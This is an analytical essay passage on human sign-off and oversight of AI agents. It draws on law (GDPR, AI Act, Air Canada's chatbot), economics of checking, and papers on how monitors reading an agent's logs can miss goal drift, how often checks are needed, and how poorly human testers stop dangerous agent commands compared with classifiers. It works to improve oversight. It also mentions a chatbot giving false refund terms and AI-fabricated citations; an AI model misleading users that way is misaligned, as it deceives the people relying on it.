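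A standard example is now the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, with a television show streaming on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Uber disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

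The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety practices, including weak supervision of operators, contributed. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

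Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's description perfectly. She had a brake pedal, watching the road was her job, and the Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the kind of job that Bainbridge and the vigilance researchers would expect people to do badly, and had then removed the colleague who might have noticed. Her lapse lasted minutes and a camera inside the car filmed it, while Uber's decisions involved many people over many months, which makes a crime much harder to prove. As a result, only Vasquez, who had the least say over how the tests worked, was convicted of a crime.

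*Meaningful human control* (2021) turns tracking and tracing into properties that engineers can design for. It requires that a person's responsibility match her ability and authority to control the system. If the €60,000 payment had been among the treasurer's dozen, the board could have held her responsible because she signed it, without investigating further. By this standard, it should also have asked who decided what the approval screen showed her.

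### Human decisions in European law

European lawmakers have required human involvement mainly to protect people affected by automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if a law authorises the decision, if it is necessary for a contract, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

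The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organisation could pay someone to click "confirm". Guidelines from the European data protection authorities therefore require more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a score for how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumer loans in almost all cases when the score is too low. In those cases, the agency has in effect made the decision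 before anyone at the bank reviews the application.

The treasurer's suppliers are mostly companies, which Article 22 doesn't protect, but the court's test is also useful for her. If she approves every payment that the agent marks as "matched", the agent may be making the decision. To find out, one would need to know what she does when the agent marks a payment wrongly.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July 2026 (National Law Review,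 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The treasurer's agent is probably not high-risk.

### Green's objection

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to do the oversight that most of them call for, so the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms by giving a false sense of security. A city council that would never let a program stop people's benefits might agree to it if an official signed each letter. The official will often miss the program's errors, and the council can blame her for them.

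Green argues that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that people are bad at some kinds of oversight but much better at others. In the experiments on AI agents, the share of bad actions that reviewers stopped varied severalfold, depending partly on what they could see and what else they had to do. Green can accept this, since he asks for this kind of evidence, but it counts against giving up on human review in general.

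Defenders of the AI Act can also say that Article 14 gives Green some of what he wants. It requires effective oversight, so a system that nobody can effectively oversee breaks the law even if officials sign off on its output. This is less reassuring because, for most high-risk uses, the company that makes the system assesses its own compliance, with no independent check.

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes safeguards that democracies apply to officials, such as making them justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having several people decide together. These safeguards are sensible for a benefits office but would be expensive to apply to 4,000 invoices a month.

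It is hard to measure how often a promise of oversight persuades a government to adopt an algorithm, because we would have to know what the government would have done without that promise. But Green's burden of proof seems right even if such promises rarely have this effect. Requiring a human to approve every decision doesn't guarantee that she prevents any errors, and an agency can find out whether she does before it relies on her.

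### Blaming the chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to place responsibility on its website's chatbot instead of the nearest person. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the website stated that the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

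Air Canada told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why the passenger, Moffatt, should have checked one part of the website against another, and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

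The tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's answer even though nobody at the airline had approved it. On the tribunal's reasoning, a company is liable for what its machine tells customers, whether or not a person signs off. So the company's responsibility doesn't depend on a sign-off, though a sign-off may help to show which person in the company should explain what happened. The case concerned liability, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

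### What an approval records

Software firms usually state in advance who is responsible for a machine's output. In *Where Accountability Lives*, a study that has not been peer reviewed, Farrag and Saber (August 2026) compared such statements with what the products do. They read the terms of seven providers and the documentation of four coding agents and of GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. The terms mostly make the user responsible for checking the agent's work, but no document described a record showing that a user had done so. GitHub's log records that someone submitted a review, but its listed fields don't include whether the reviewer approved the change or what they looked at, and the entry expires after 180 days.

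The terms of Cursor, a coding tool, make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions. Cursor also offers a product that rates the risk of a proposed change and approves it if the risk is below a limit the user set earlier. According to Farrag and Saber, the approval is the same whether a person or the product's classifier made the judgement. GitHub's log can mark actions by AI agents, but these approvals can run under a user's or team's account, and the documentation doesn't cover whether they would be marked.

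On an ordinary reading of the contract, a user who delegates the evaluation is still responsible for it, and Farrag and Saber don't claim that responsibility has passed to the classifier. The problem arises when someone investigating a failure finds an approval and can't tell whether anybody read the change. Approvals that certainly came from people raise a similar doubt. When GitHub requires a person's approval before running automated checks on an agent's code, that person can give it without reading the code.

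The study covers what companies publish, not how programmers work, and its account of Cursor's product rests largely on one page. Later readers refuted five of its eight original claims that something was missing from the documentation, so its remaining claims of this kind call for some caution. It also doesn't show that a missing record has harmed anyone. But the arrangement is spreading. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let its own AI reviewer approve changes, though the option is off by default.

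If the treasurer's software worked this way, it would write "approved" beside a €150,000 invoice that she had studied for twenty minutes, and also beside thousands that the agent had let through. To an auditor, it would look as if someone approved every payment.

### Respect for the person affected

Some people think that, out of respect for the person affected, a human should make certain decisions even if a machine would be just as accurate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the Holy See takes this view of autonomous weapons. It holds that letting a machine control whether a person lives or dies is wrong in principle, however advanced the machine is.

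In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, the person who judges should be someone who could be judged in turn. A judge who sends a man to prison knows that she could one day be on trial herself, and has some idea what prison would be like. A program can't be in that position, even if it gives the same sentence.

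No test of accuracy can refute this argument, but if human judges made more mistakes than the machine, insisting on them would send more innocent people to prison. It would be hard to justify that to those people as a mark of respect, so respect would be at best one consideration to weigh against the errors. Human judges can also be prejudiced or bored, and an official who confirms two hundred refusals in a morning shows the applicants no more respect than leaving the decision to the program would. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that people have a general right to a human decision and thinks they have a better claim to a well-calibrated machine.

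People seem to want somebody who will listen to them and can change the outcome. That can happen after the machine has decided, as when someone uses the GDPR's right to human intervention. Someone killed by a weapon can't appeal, so the case for a human decision beforehand is much stronger for weapons. It is very weak for routine payments, because a supplier who gets the right money on time has no reason to feel insulted. But if the agent blocks a small supplier as a suspected fraudster and he can't pay his staff, he has a good claim to speak to someone who can release the money.

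### Conditions for a real sign-off

Someone who signs off on an action is responsible for that action, and not only for clicking, if she had a fair chance to judge it. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs the power to affect the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that fit the role. The conditions below are similar, but a company can test each one before it relies on anyone's approval.

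| Condition | How to test it | What it would mean for the treasurer |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Show reviewers requests that differ only in the fact that matters, and see whether their answers differ | The request shows the old account number, the new one and where the new one came from |
| Time | Compare how long reviewers have with how long a careful check takes | She can hold a payment until she has telephoned the supplier |
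| Competence | Plant bad requests in ordinary work, without warning, and count how many reviewers stop | She stops most forged changes of bank details, even late on a busy day |
| Power to refuse | Look at what happened after earlier refusals | The payment waits, and nobody penalises her for the delay |
| Record | Ask an outsider to work out from the log who judged what, and on what evidence | The log names the exact account she approved, what she checked, and whether she or the agent decided |

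The tests don't determine what level of performance is acceptable. Stopping eight forgeries in ten may be enough for small invoices if a bank can recall the money, but it is far too few for a weapon. The competence test has to take place during normal work. Vasquez was capable of seeing a pedestrian and braking, but Uber needed to find out whether operators alone in a car would still be watching the road after hours without incident.

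Unlike the other conditions, the record doesn't affect whether the treasurer was responsible, only whether anyone can establish it. It should identify exactly what she approved. On GitHub, someone with permission to edit the code can change it after a reviewer approves it, and the new version may be merged automatically unless the project has turned on extra controls. A payment system has the same weakness if an account number can change between her approval and the transfer. Requiring her to write a reason for each approval may not help much, for the reason Bainbridge gave about operators' logs.

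If a condition fails, much of the responsibility for a bad payment falls on whoever designed the approval. But the treasurer is still responsible for continuing to sign when she knew she couldn't judge what she was signing. She could refuse to sign, or state what her signature covers. A note such as "amount checked, account number not checked" would stop others from relying on a check she hadn't made and show the board that nobody was making it.

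## Whether confirmations gain value as they become rarer (from 2015)

With a dozen payments a month, the treasurer has time to telephone each supplier, hold the money and write down what she checked, which she could never do for 4,000. Each of her dozen approvals may therefore be worth more than one of the thousands she used to give. Economists made a similar argument about human work in general well before companies had AI agents.

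### The last human link

Autor (2015) asks in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* why two centuries of labour-saving machinery have not put most people out of work. Part of his answer is that when machines take over some steps of a job, they usually make the remaining steps more valuable. He illustrates this with the O-ring model, which Kremer introduced in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) and named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, one bad step ruins the whole product, so the chance that the product is good equals the reliabilities of all the steps multiplied together. Kremer used the model to explain why people who make few mistakes tend to work with each other, and why output rises so steeply with skill.

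Suppose nine machines and one person each carry out one step in making a product, which is good only if every step succeeds. If each machine works 90 per cent of the time, all nine work 0.9⁹ of the time, or about 39 per cent. Raising the person's reliability by 0.1, say from 0.8 to 0.9, then raises the chance of a good product by 0.1 × 0.387, or 0.039. If each machine works 99 per cent of the time, all nine work about 91 per cent of the time, and the same human improvement adds 0.091. The gain is more than twice as large because less of the person's good work goes into products that fail at another step.

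Autor's real example is the bank teller. Cash machines in the United States increased from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of tellers grew from 500,000 to about 550,000 between 1980 and 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling other services.

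Autor warns against treating this case as typical. Workers gain only if they can do the tasks that machines make more valuable, and their pay may not rise much if plenty of other people can do those tasks too. The second limit matters for confirmations because almost anyone can click "approve". If the O-ring argument applies to the treasurer at all, it applies to her ability to judge a payment.

### Links and checks

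The argument probably does not apply to her, because the agent now carries out every step of the payment and she checks the result. Better machines have opposite effects on the value of doing a step and the value of checking the result.

Suppose a reviewer inspects the output of the same nine machines, correcting some share of the faulty products and leaving the good ones alone. If she catches an extra tenth of the faulty products, the chance of a good product rises by a tenth of the machines' combined failure rate. With 90 per cent machines, that is 0.1 × 0.613, or 0.061. With 99 per cent machines, it is 0.1 × 0.086, or about 0.009. The same improvement in her reviewing is worth about a seventh as much with the better machines, because there are far fewer faulty products to catch.

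Real reviewers also refuse good payments by mistake, and the O-ring argument is right about these mistakes. A wrongful refusal spoils a payment that would otherwise have been fine, so avoiding it is worth more when nearly all payments are fine. If the treasurer reduces her wrongful refusals by a tenth of all good payments, the gain is 0.039 with the worse machines and 0.091 with the better ones, the same as before. So as her agent improves, it becomes more important that she doesn't hold up good payments and less important that she spots bad ones. This is probably not what people mean when they say that human confirmation is becoming more valuable.

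*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives the rarity argument some support. In its model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time between her tasks, so when a machine takes over one, she has more time for the others and does them better. If the treasurer used to spend 60 hours a month on payments and kept those hours for the dozen that still need her approval, she could spend five hours on each. Her approvals would then be worth more partly because there are fewer of them.

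This depends on her using the time for checking and on the company letting her keep it, but companies usually buy such agents to save time. In Yan's experiment with the travel assistant, people who saw fewer prompts approved a larger share of the excessive actions that reached them, although the comparison wasn't quite fair. Better tools also don't always make judgement more valuable. In an earlier model, from *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) assume that such tools replace the skill of carrying out a task, but find that whether they complement human judgement depends on the type of tool.

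### Checking as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a much bolder claim in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect AI to do most measurable work at almost no cost, so that economic growth will depend on how much of this work people can check. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of checking the result falls slowly if at all, because checking takes human time and experience. As the gap between the two costs widens, machines do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

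Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm may still profit from using such work unchecked, because it gets the gains while other people bear much of the risk. They think the cost of checking also explains why the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds.

The claim rests on several assumptions. One is that human checking can't become cheaper as fast as machine work does, though Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in tools and training to speed up checking. Another is that the supply of good checkers will shrink. Beginners used to learn by doing routine work, which machines now do, a problem Bainbridge raised about plant operators in 1983. Experts are also turning what they know into training data for their replacements. A third assumption is that AI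 is a poor substitute for human checkers. Catalini and colleagues say that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems share blind spots.

The first assumption fits the treasurer's job quite well. Calling a supplier takes as long as it did twenty years ago, while preparing a payment now costs almost nothing, so the call accounts for most of the cost of a properly checked payment. That larger share does not by itself make the call more useful. If the call prevents no more loss than it used to, the company may stop making it.

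Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show why a company might be right to drop some checks. They describe a data scientist who lets AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, then reads only the report. In their model, checking a chain costs the firm the same however many steps the AI does. If the AI is good enough at fetching data, the firm will let it do this even if the data scientist would do it better, because a human step in the middle would break the chain and add another check.

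Each remaining check then covers more steps, as one would expect from the rarity argument. But checks are rare in Demirer and colleagues' work because firms can manage without the others, and in Catalini and colleagues' work because people can't do enough of them. An outsider couldn't tell which reason applied by counting the treasurer's approvals.

Demirer and colleagues also assume that it takes no longer to check a report after three AI steps than after two. This is reasonable if the report contains everything a reader needs to judge it. But if the AI fetched last year's data by mistake and analyzed it flawlessly, reading the report more carefully may not reveal the mistake.

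### What the record can't show

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. They consider a system whose goal a person or institution has authorised, and a monitor that reads the system's complete internal record, including its inputs, outputs and logs. They ask whether the monitor can always detect drift, meaning any departure from the authorised goal.

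Suppose two runs of the system could leave exactly the same record, although the system kept to its goal in one and drifted in the other. The monitor receives the same information both times, so it gives the same answer both times and is wrong about one of the runs. The same is true of every additional monitor that reads the same record.

Their everyday example is a bibliography. An entry with an author, title, journal and year looks the same whether the article exists or an AI made it up, so someone has to search for the article. They also describe an agent that has to update a service and reaches it through an alias, a nickname for the real address. If somebody secretly points the alias at a different service, everything the agent reads and writes stays the same, but it updates the wrong service.

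The treasurer's €60,000 payment is a similar case. A real supplier who has changed banks might send an email identical to the fraudster's. The agent's log would then contain the same email, update and transfer, whether or not the money went to the supplier. Someone has to bring in a fact from outside the log, for instance by calling the supplier on a number the company already had. Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for the point where such outside information or judgement enters a system.

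The result holds only where two such runs are possible, which someone has to establish for each system, and it rules out only a monitor that is never wrong. A program that flags every emailed change of bank details would catch the fraud but would also flag honest suppliers, and this could be a very good trade-off.

The proof shows that some checks need information from outside the record, but it doesn't show that a person has to supply it. If the treasurer reads only the log before approving the payment, she can't tell the two cases apart any more than a program reading the same log can. A program that checks the name on the account with the bank might do better than she does.

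Li and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. For any program, one can build a system that simulates it and changes its goal if the simulated program stops. A program that could always predict whether such systems keep their goals could therefore predict whether any program will stop, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that. An engineer may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe, or to test it over a fixed period. The treasurer has a more practical reason to keep checking the agent after she has switched it on, since strangers can send it emails.

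### How far apart the checks can be

Li and colleagues go on to ask how often someone should check. They divide a long job into units, such as one round of writing and testing code. Let *p* be the chance that a unit is right, given that all the earlier ones were. The chance that *L* units in a row are right is then at least *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*ᴸ. A designer chooses a target for this chance, written τ, and the longest permissible stretch between checks is

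L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a target of one half and units that are right 95 per cent of the time, L* is 13. At 99 per cent it is 68, and at 99.9 per cent it is 692.

A target of one half is lax, since it allows an even chance that something has gone wrong before anyone looks. If the designer wanted a 90 per cent chance that everything was right, the 95 per cent system would need a check after every two units. For any fixed target, though, a more reliable system can be checked less often.

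This makes it possible to test the rarity argument on the treasurer's 4,000 payments. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real agent. In this example, each payment counts as one unit and the target is one half. The agent prepares the payments in batches of L* and sends no money from a batch until the treasurer has checked it.

| Chance that each payment is right | Payments per check | Checks a month | Wrong payments per check, if errors are isolated | Wrong payments per check, if the first error spoils the rest of the batch |
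|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 308 | 0.65 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 68 | 59 | 0.68 | 19 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 6 | 0.69 | 193 |

Isolated errors are mistakes that have no effect on the next invoice, such as paying one invoice twice. The expected number of these errors in a batch is the number of payments multiplied by the chance that each is wrong. As the agent improves, the batches grow at almost the same rate as the errors become rarer, so the expected number per batch stays almost the same. The treasurer goes from 308 checks a month to six, but each check is worth hardly any more than before.

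Each batch also takes longer to check. If she needs a minute to compare one account number with the one on file, a batch of 13 takes 13 minutes and a batch of 692 takes over eleven hours. She finds about three wrong payments an hour with the worst agent and about one every seventeen hours with the best. If the company gives her only an hour for the larger batch, she will check a small part of it or check it all badly.

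The last column describes mistakes that spread. Suppose the agent starts using a corrupted list of account numbers and takes every later number in the batch from it. A payment is then right only if the agent made no mistake on it or any earlier payment, so the chance that the *i*th payment is wrong is 1 − *p*ⁱ. Adding these chances over the whole batch gives the figures in the column. In this case, each check protects about fifty times as many payments with the best agent as with the worst.

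When errors spread, checks do seem to gain value as they become rarer, because more is at stake in each one. But the share of payments that go wrong before the check is about 28 or 29 per cent with all three agents. By following the spacing rule, the treasurer uses the whole improvement in the agent to make fewer checks, and none of it to reduce the damage done before each one. She could get a similar rise in the value of each check with an unchanged agent by leaving it unchecked for longer. With the 99 per cent agent, a check after 13 payments would find about 0.9 spoilt ones on average, compared with 19 after 68, but finding more at each check is not a reason to check less often.

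How often errors spread in practice is an open question. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which language models that answered without reasoning first made more errors per step once they had already made some. A model that reasoned first stayed fairly accurate after a hundred turns. Most invoices are largely unrelated, so the treasurer's ordinary errors probably don't spread. A false account number in a supplier's record is an intermediate case because it misdirects every later payment to that supplier but no payments to anyone else.

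### Asking about the right payments

A confirmation can also become more valuable if the agent chooses its questions well. Suppose four of the 4,000 payments are forged, each for €60,000, and the treasurer recognises a forgery whenever the agent asks her about one. Each question would save the company €60 on average, whether the agent asked about a dozen payments at random or about all 4,000. But if it chose a dozen that included three of the forgeries, each question would save €15,000 on average.

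The number of questions is the same in the first case and the last, so it can't explain the difference. Dropping pointless questions raises the average value of those asked, but each remaining question is worth only what it was before. An agent that could choose its questions this well would also hardly need the treasurer, because it could hold the dozen payments and make its own enquiries. Her real agent chose less well, since it never asked about the forged payment.

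### How good the checker is

So far the treasurer has caught every error that she looked at. Li and colleagues allow for checkers who miss some. They work out an upper limit on the risk that at least one check in a long job leaves a fault uncorrected. For a job of *n* units with a check after every *L*, it is

1 − [pᴸ + (1 − pᴸ)q]ᵏ

where *k* is the number of checks and *q* is the chance that a check corrects a faulty stretch. The part in square brackets is the chance that a stretch either was right to begin with or is right after the check.

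In their example, a job has 100 units, each right 95 per cent of the time, and a check after every 13 units, which makes eight checks. If each check corrects 99 per cent of faulty stretches, the risk that a fault remains is at most 3.8 per cent. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, though they were working on somebody else's project and knew it was a study. Using 13.6 per cent in the same formula raises the upper limit on the risk to 98.7 per cent.

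The 98.7 per cent figure is an upper limit on how often such a job would fail, and the true rate could be much lower. The agent may correct its own mistakes before anyone checks, or be more reliable than the formula assumes. Refusing one dangerous command is also a different task from finding and repairing a fault in a stretch of 13 steps. The calculation shows only that the spacing rule guarantees almost nothing when the checker is this poor. The schedule is the same in both cases, with eight checks in the same places.

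For the 99 per cent checker, the formula's limit on the risk falls from 3.8 per cent to about 1 per cent if the only check comes at the end of the job. Li and colleagues explain that the two figures measure different things, so the drop is not in itself a reason to check as rarely as possible. The higher figure counts every failed check along the way, even if someone repairs the fault later. The lower one also assumes that a person can still put right almost anything after a hundred steps. A person couldn't undo a transfer abroad made at step 20, so Li and colleagues recommend a check before any serious irreversible action, however far apart the other checks are.

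### Leaving the checks to machines

If people check this badly, it may be better to let machines do it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent in the same test, which puts the formula's limit on the risk at about 36 per cent. That is far from safe but much lower than 98.7 per cent. Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped very little.

Li and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two did better alone. People who check a good system sometimes miss its errors and sometimes turn its right answers into wrong ones. So a human confirmation can have negative value, and in those cases making confirmations rarer would be an improvement.

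Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots is a serious objection, and the proof about records helps to show when it applies. If the second AI reads the same email as the first and has no other information, it can't rule out a perfect forgery, however clever it is. Neither can the treasurer, and the testers' poor results with the commands that the classifier missed suggest that people and machines may find some of the same cases hard. An automatic check that gets its facts from the supplier's bank doesn't share that blind spot. Whether a person or a program does the checking therefore matters less than whether the checker has a source of information that the fraudster doesn't control.

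Li and colleagues accept much of this, despite their paper's title. They think machines can take over routine checks in work where a clear specification defines what is correct. One of their examples is settlement reconciliation, which compares what a company owed with what it paid. People would review the specification and the checking program beforehand, and might hardly ever look at individual payments. They also mention experiments in which safety improved when a weaker but trusted AI monitored a stronger one and passed a limited number of cases to human auditors.

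### When an agent should ask

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested a schedule of confirmations on people. They first watched eight people use commercial agents that mostly asked for confirmation at the end, which seven of them disliked. When the result was wrong, participants usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

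Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a model for calculating when the agent should stop and ask. Every check takes the user some time. Waiting longer means fewer checks, but if something has gone wrong, she has more steps to search through and the agent has more to redo. The model uses the reliability of each step and the time needed for each activity, and works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected time. Like the last column of the treasurer's table, it assumes that everything after a mistake is wrong.

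They then had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking along the way, rather than only at the end, cut the average task time by 13.5 per cent, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it.

The benefit depended almost entirely on when the mistake happened. If it came early, the intermediate checks saved about 29 per cent of the time. If it came in the middle of the task, they saved about 2 per cent, and if it came late, the task took 4.5 per cent longer than with a single check at the end. This is good evidence that a well-timed check can be worth more than another in the same task, because it stops the agent from building on a mistake.

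The study by Zhou and colleagues is weaker evidence about what happens as agents improve. They set the agent's reliability at 87.5 to 93 per cent per step, and each task they compared contained a planted mistake. In a task without mistakes, the extra checks would only have taken up time. They also counted only time, so an email to the wrong person counted the same as a wrongly cropped photograph if both took a minute to redo. They suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

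In their model, an agent that proves reliable asks less often because each question then saves less time. This nearly reverses the rarity argument, because the questions become rare after losing value. One participant compared it to supervising a new employee, whose work she would check in stages until she had seen him do it correctly several times. Zhou and colleagues think that as mistakes become rare, confirmations will matter less for catching them and more for keeping people's trust in the agent at the right level.

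People also spent 38 per cent less time on each intermediate confirmation, because they had to think only about the most recent steps. This is evidence against Demirer and colleagues' assumption that a check takes the same effort however much work came before it, at least when people have to look through the work as well as the result.

### What else a confirmation does

All of these calculations measure a confirmation by the errors it catches. Machines may well take over much of the work of catching errors, and where they do it better, a human check loses most of its value, however rare it is. But the treasurer's approvals can have two other uses that an accurate automatic check doesn't replace.

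One role of human confirmation is to authorise the agent's goals. A program can check whether a payment is within the €100,000 limit, but somebody has to decide whether there should be a limit and what it should be. The company might also decide to pay a struggling supplier early, against its usual rule, because it depends on him. No record of past payments could show that this was right, because the decision changes what the company wants.

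Li and colleagues conclude that human judgement cannot be eliminated here. This follows partly from their definitions, because they consider only systems that serve human purposes and take the goal to be whatever an authorised person or institution has set. An AI might suggest a better limit than the treasurer would have chosen, and the board could let it adjust the limit every week. The authority would still come from the board, but no one would have approved the new figure. So their argument shows that authority has to come from a person or institution at the start, but leaves open how often anyone has to be involved after that.

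The rarity argument is strongest for decisions of this kind. Suppose the company makes 300 payments a month of between €20,000 and €100,000. When the treasurer raised the limit from €20,000 to €100,000, she stopped confirming 3,600 payments a year. If that decision was a mistake, it affects all of them, much as the first error spoils the rest of the batch in the table. A careful decision about the agent's instructions protects more as the agent does more work under each instruction, again because more depends on the decision. If the company gave the agent half as many payments, the same decision would be worth about half as much, even if she made such decisions just as rarely.

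An approval can also make someone answerable for a particular payment. The treasurer is already answerable for choosing the agent and keeping it running. If she approves the €150,000 invoice after a fair chance to judge it, she is answerable for that payment too. This is close to what Bakhtin meant by a signature. If a program can't answer for anything, even a perfect automatic check couldn't take on this responsibility for her.

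It is less clear that this kind of value grows as confirmations become rarer. A supplier who has lost his money is owed the same explanation whether the treasurer signed twelve payments that month or 4,000. She is more likely to be able to give it if she signed twelve, because she may remember why she approved each one, but that advantage comes from the time she spent on them. If she clicked through all twelve in a minute, she could explain them no better than the old batches.

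A company that only wanted someone to answer for its payments wouldn't need confirmations. It could write in that person's contract that she is responsible for every payment the agent makes, and never show her a prompt. Before signing, she would be wise to ask for the power to stop the agent and a say in what it checks.
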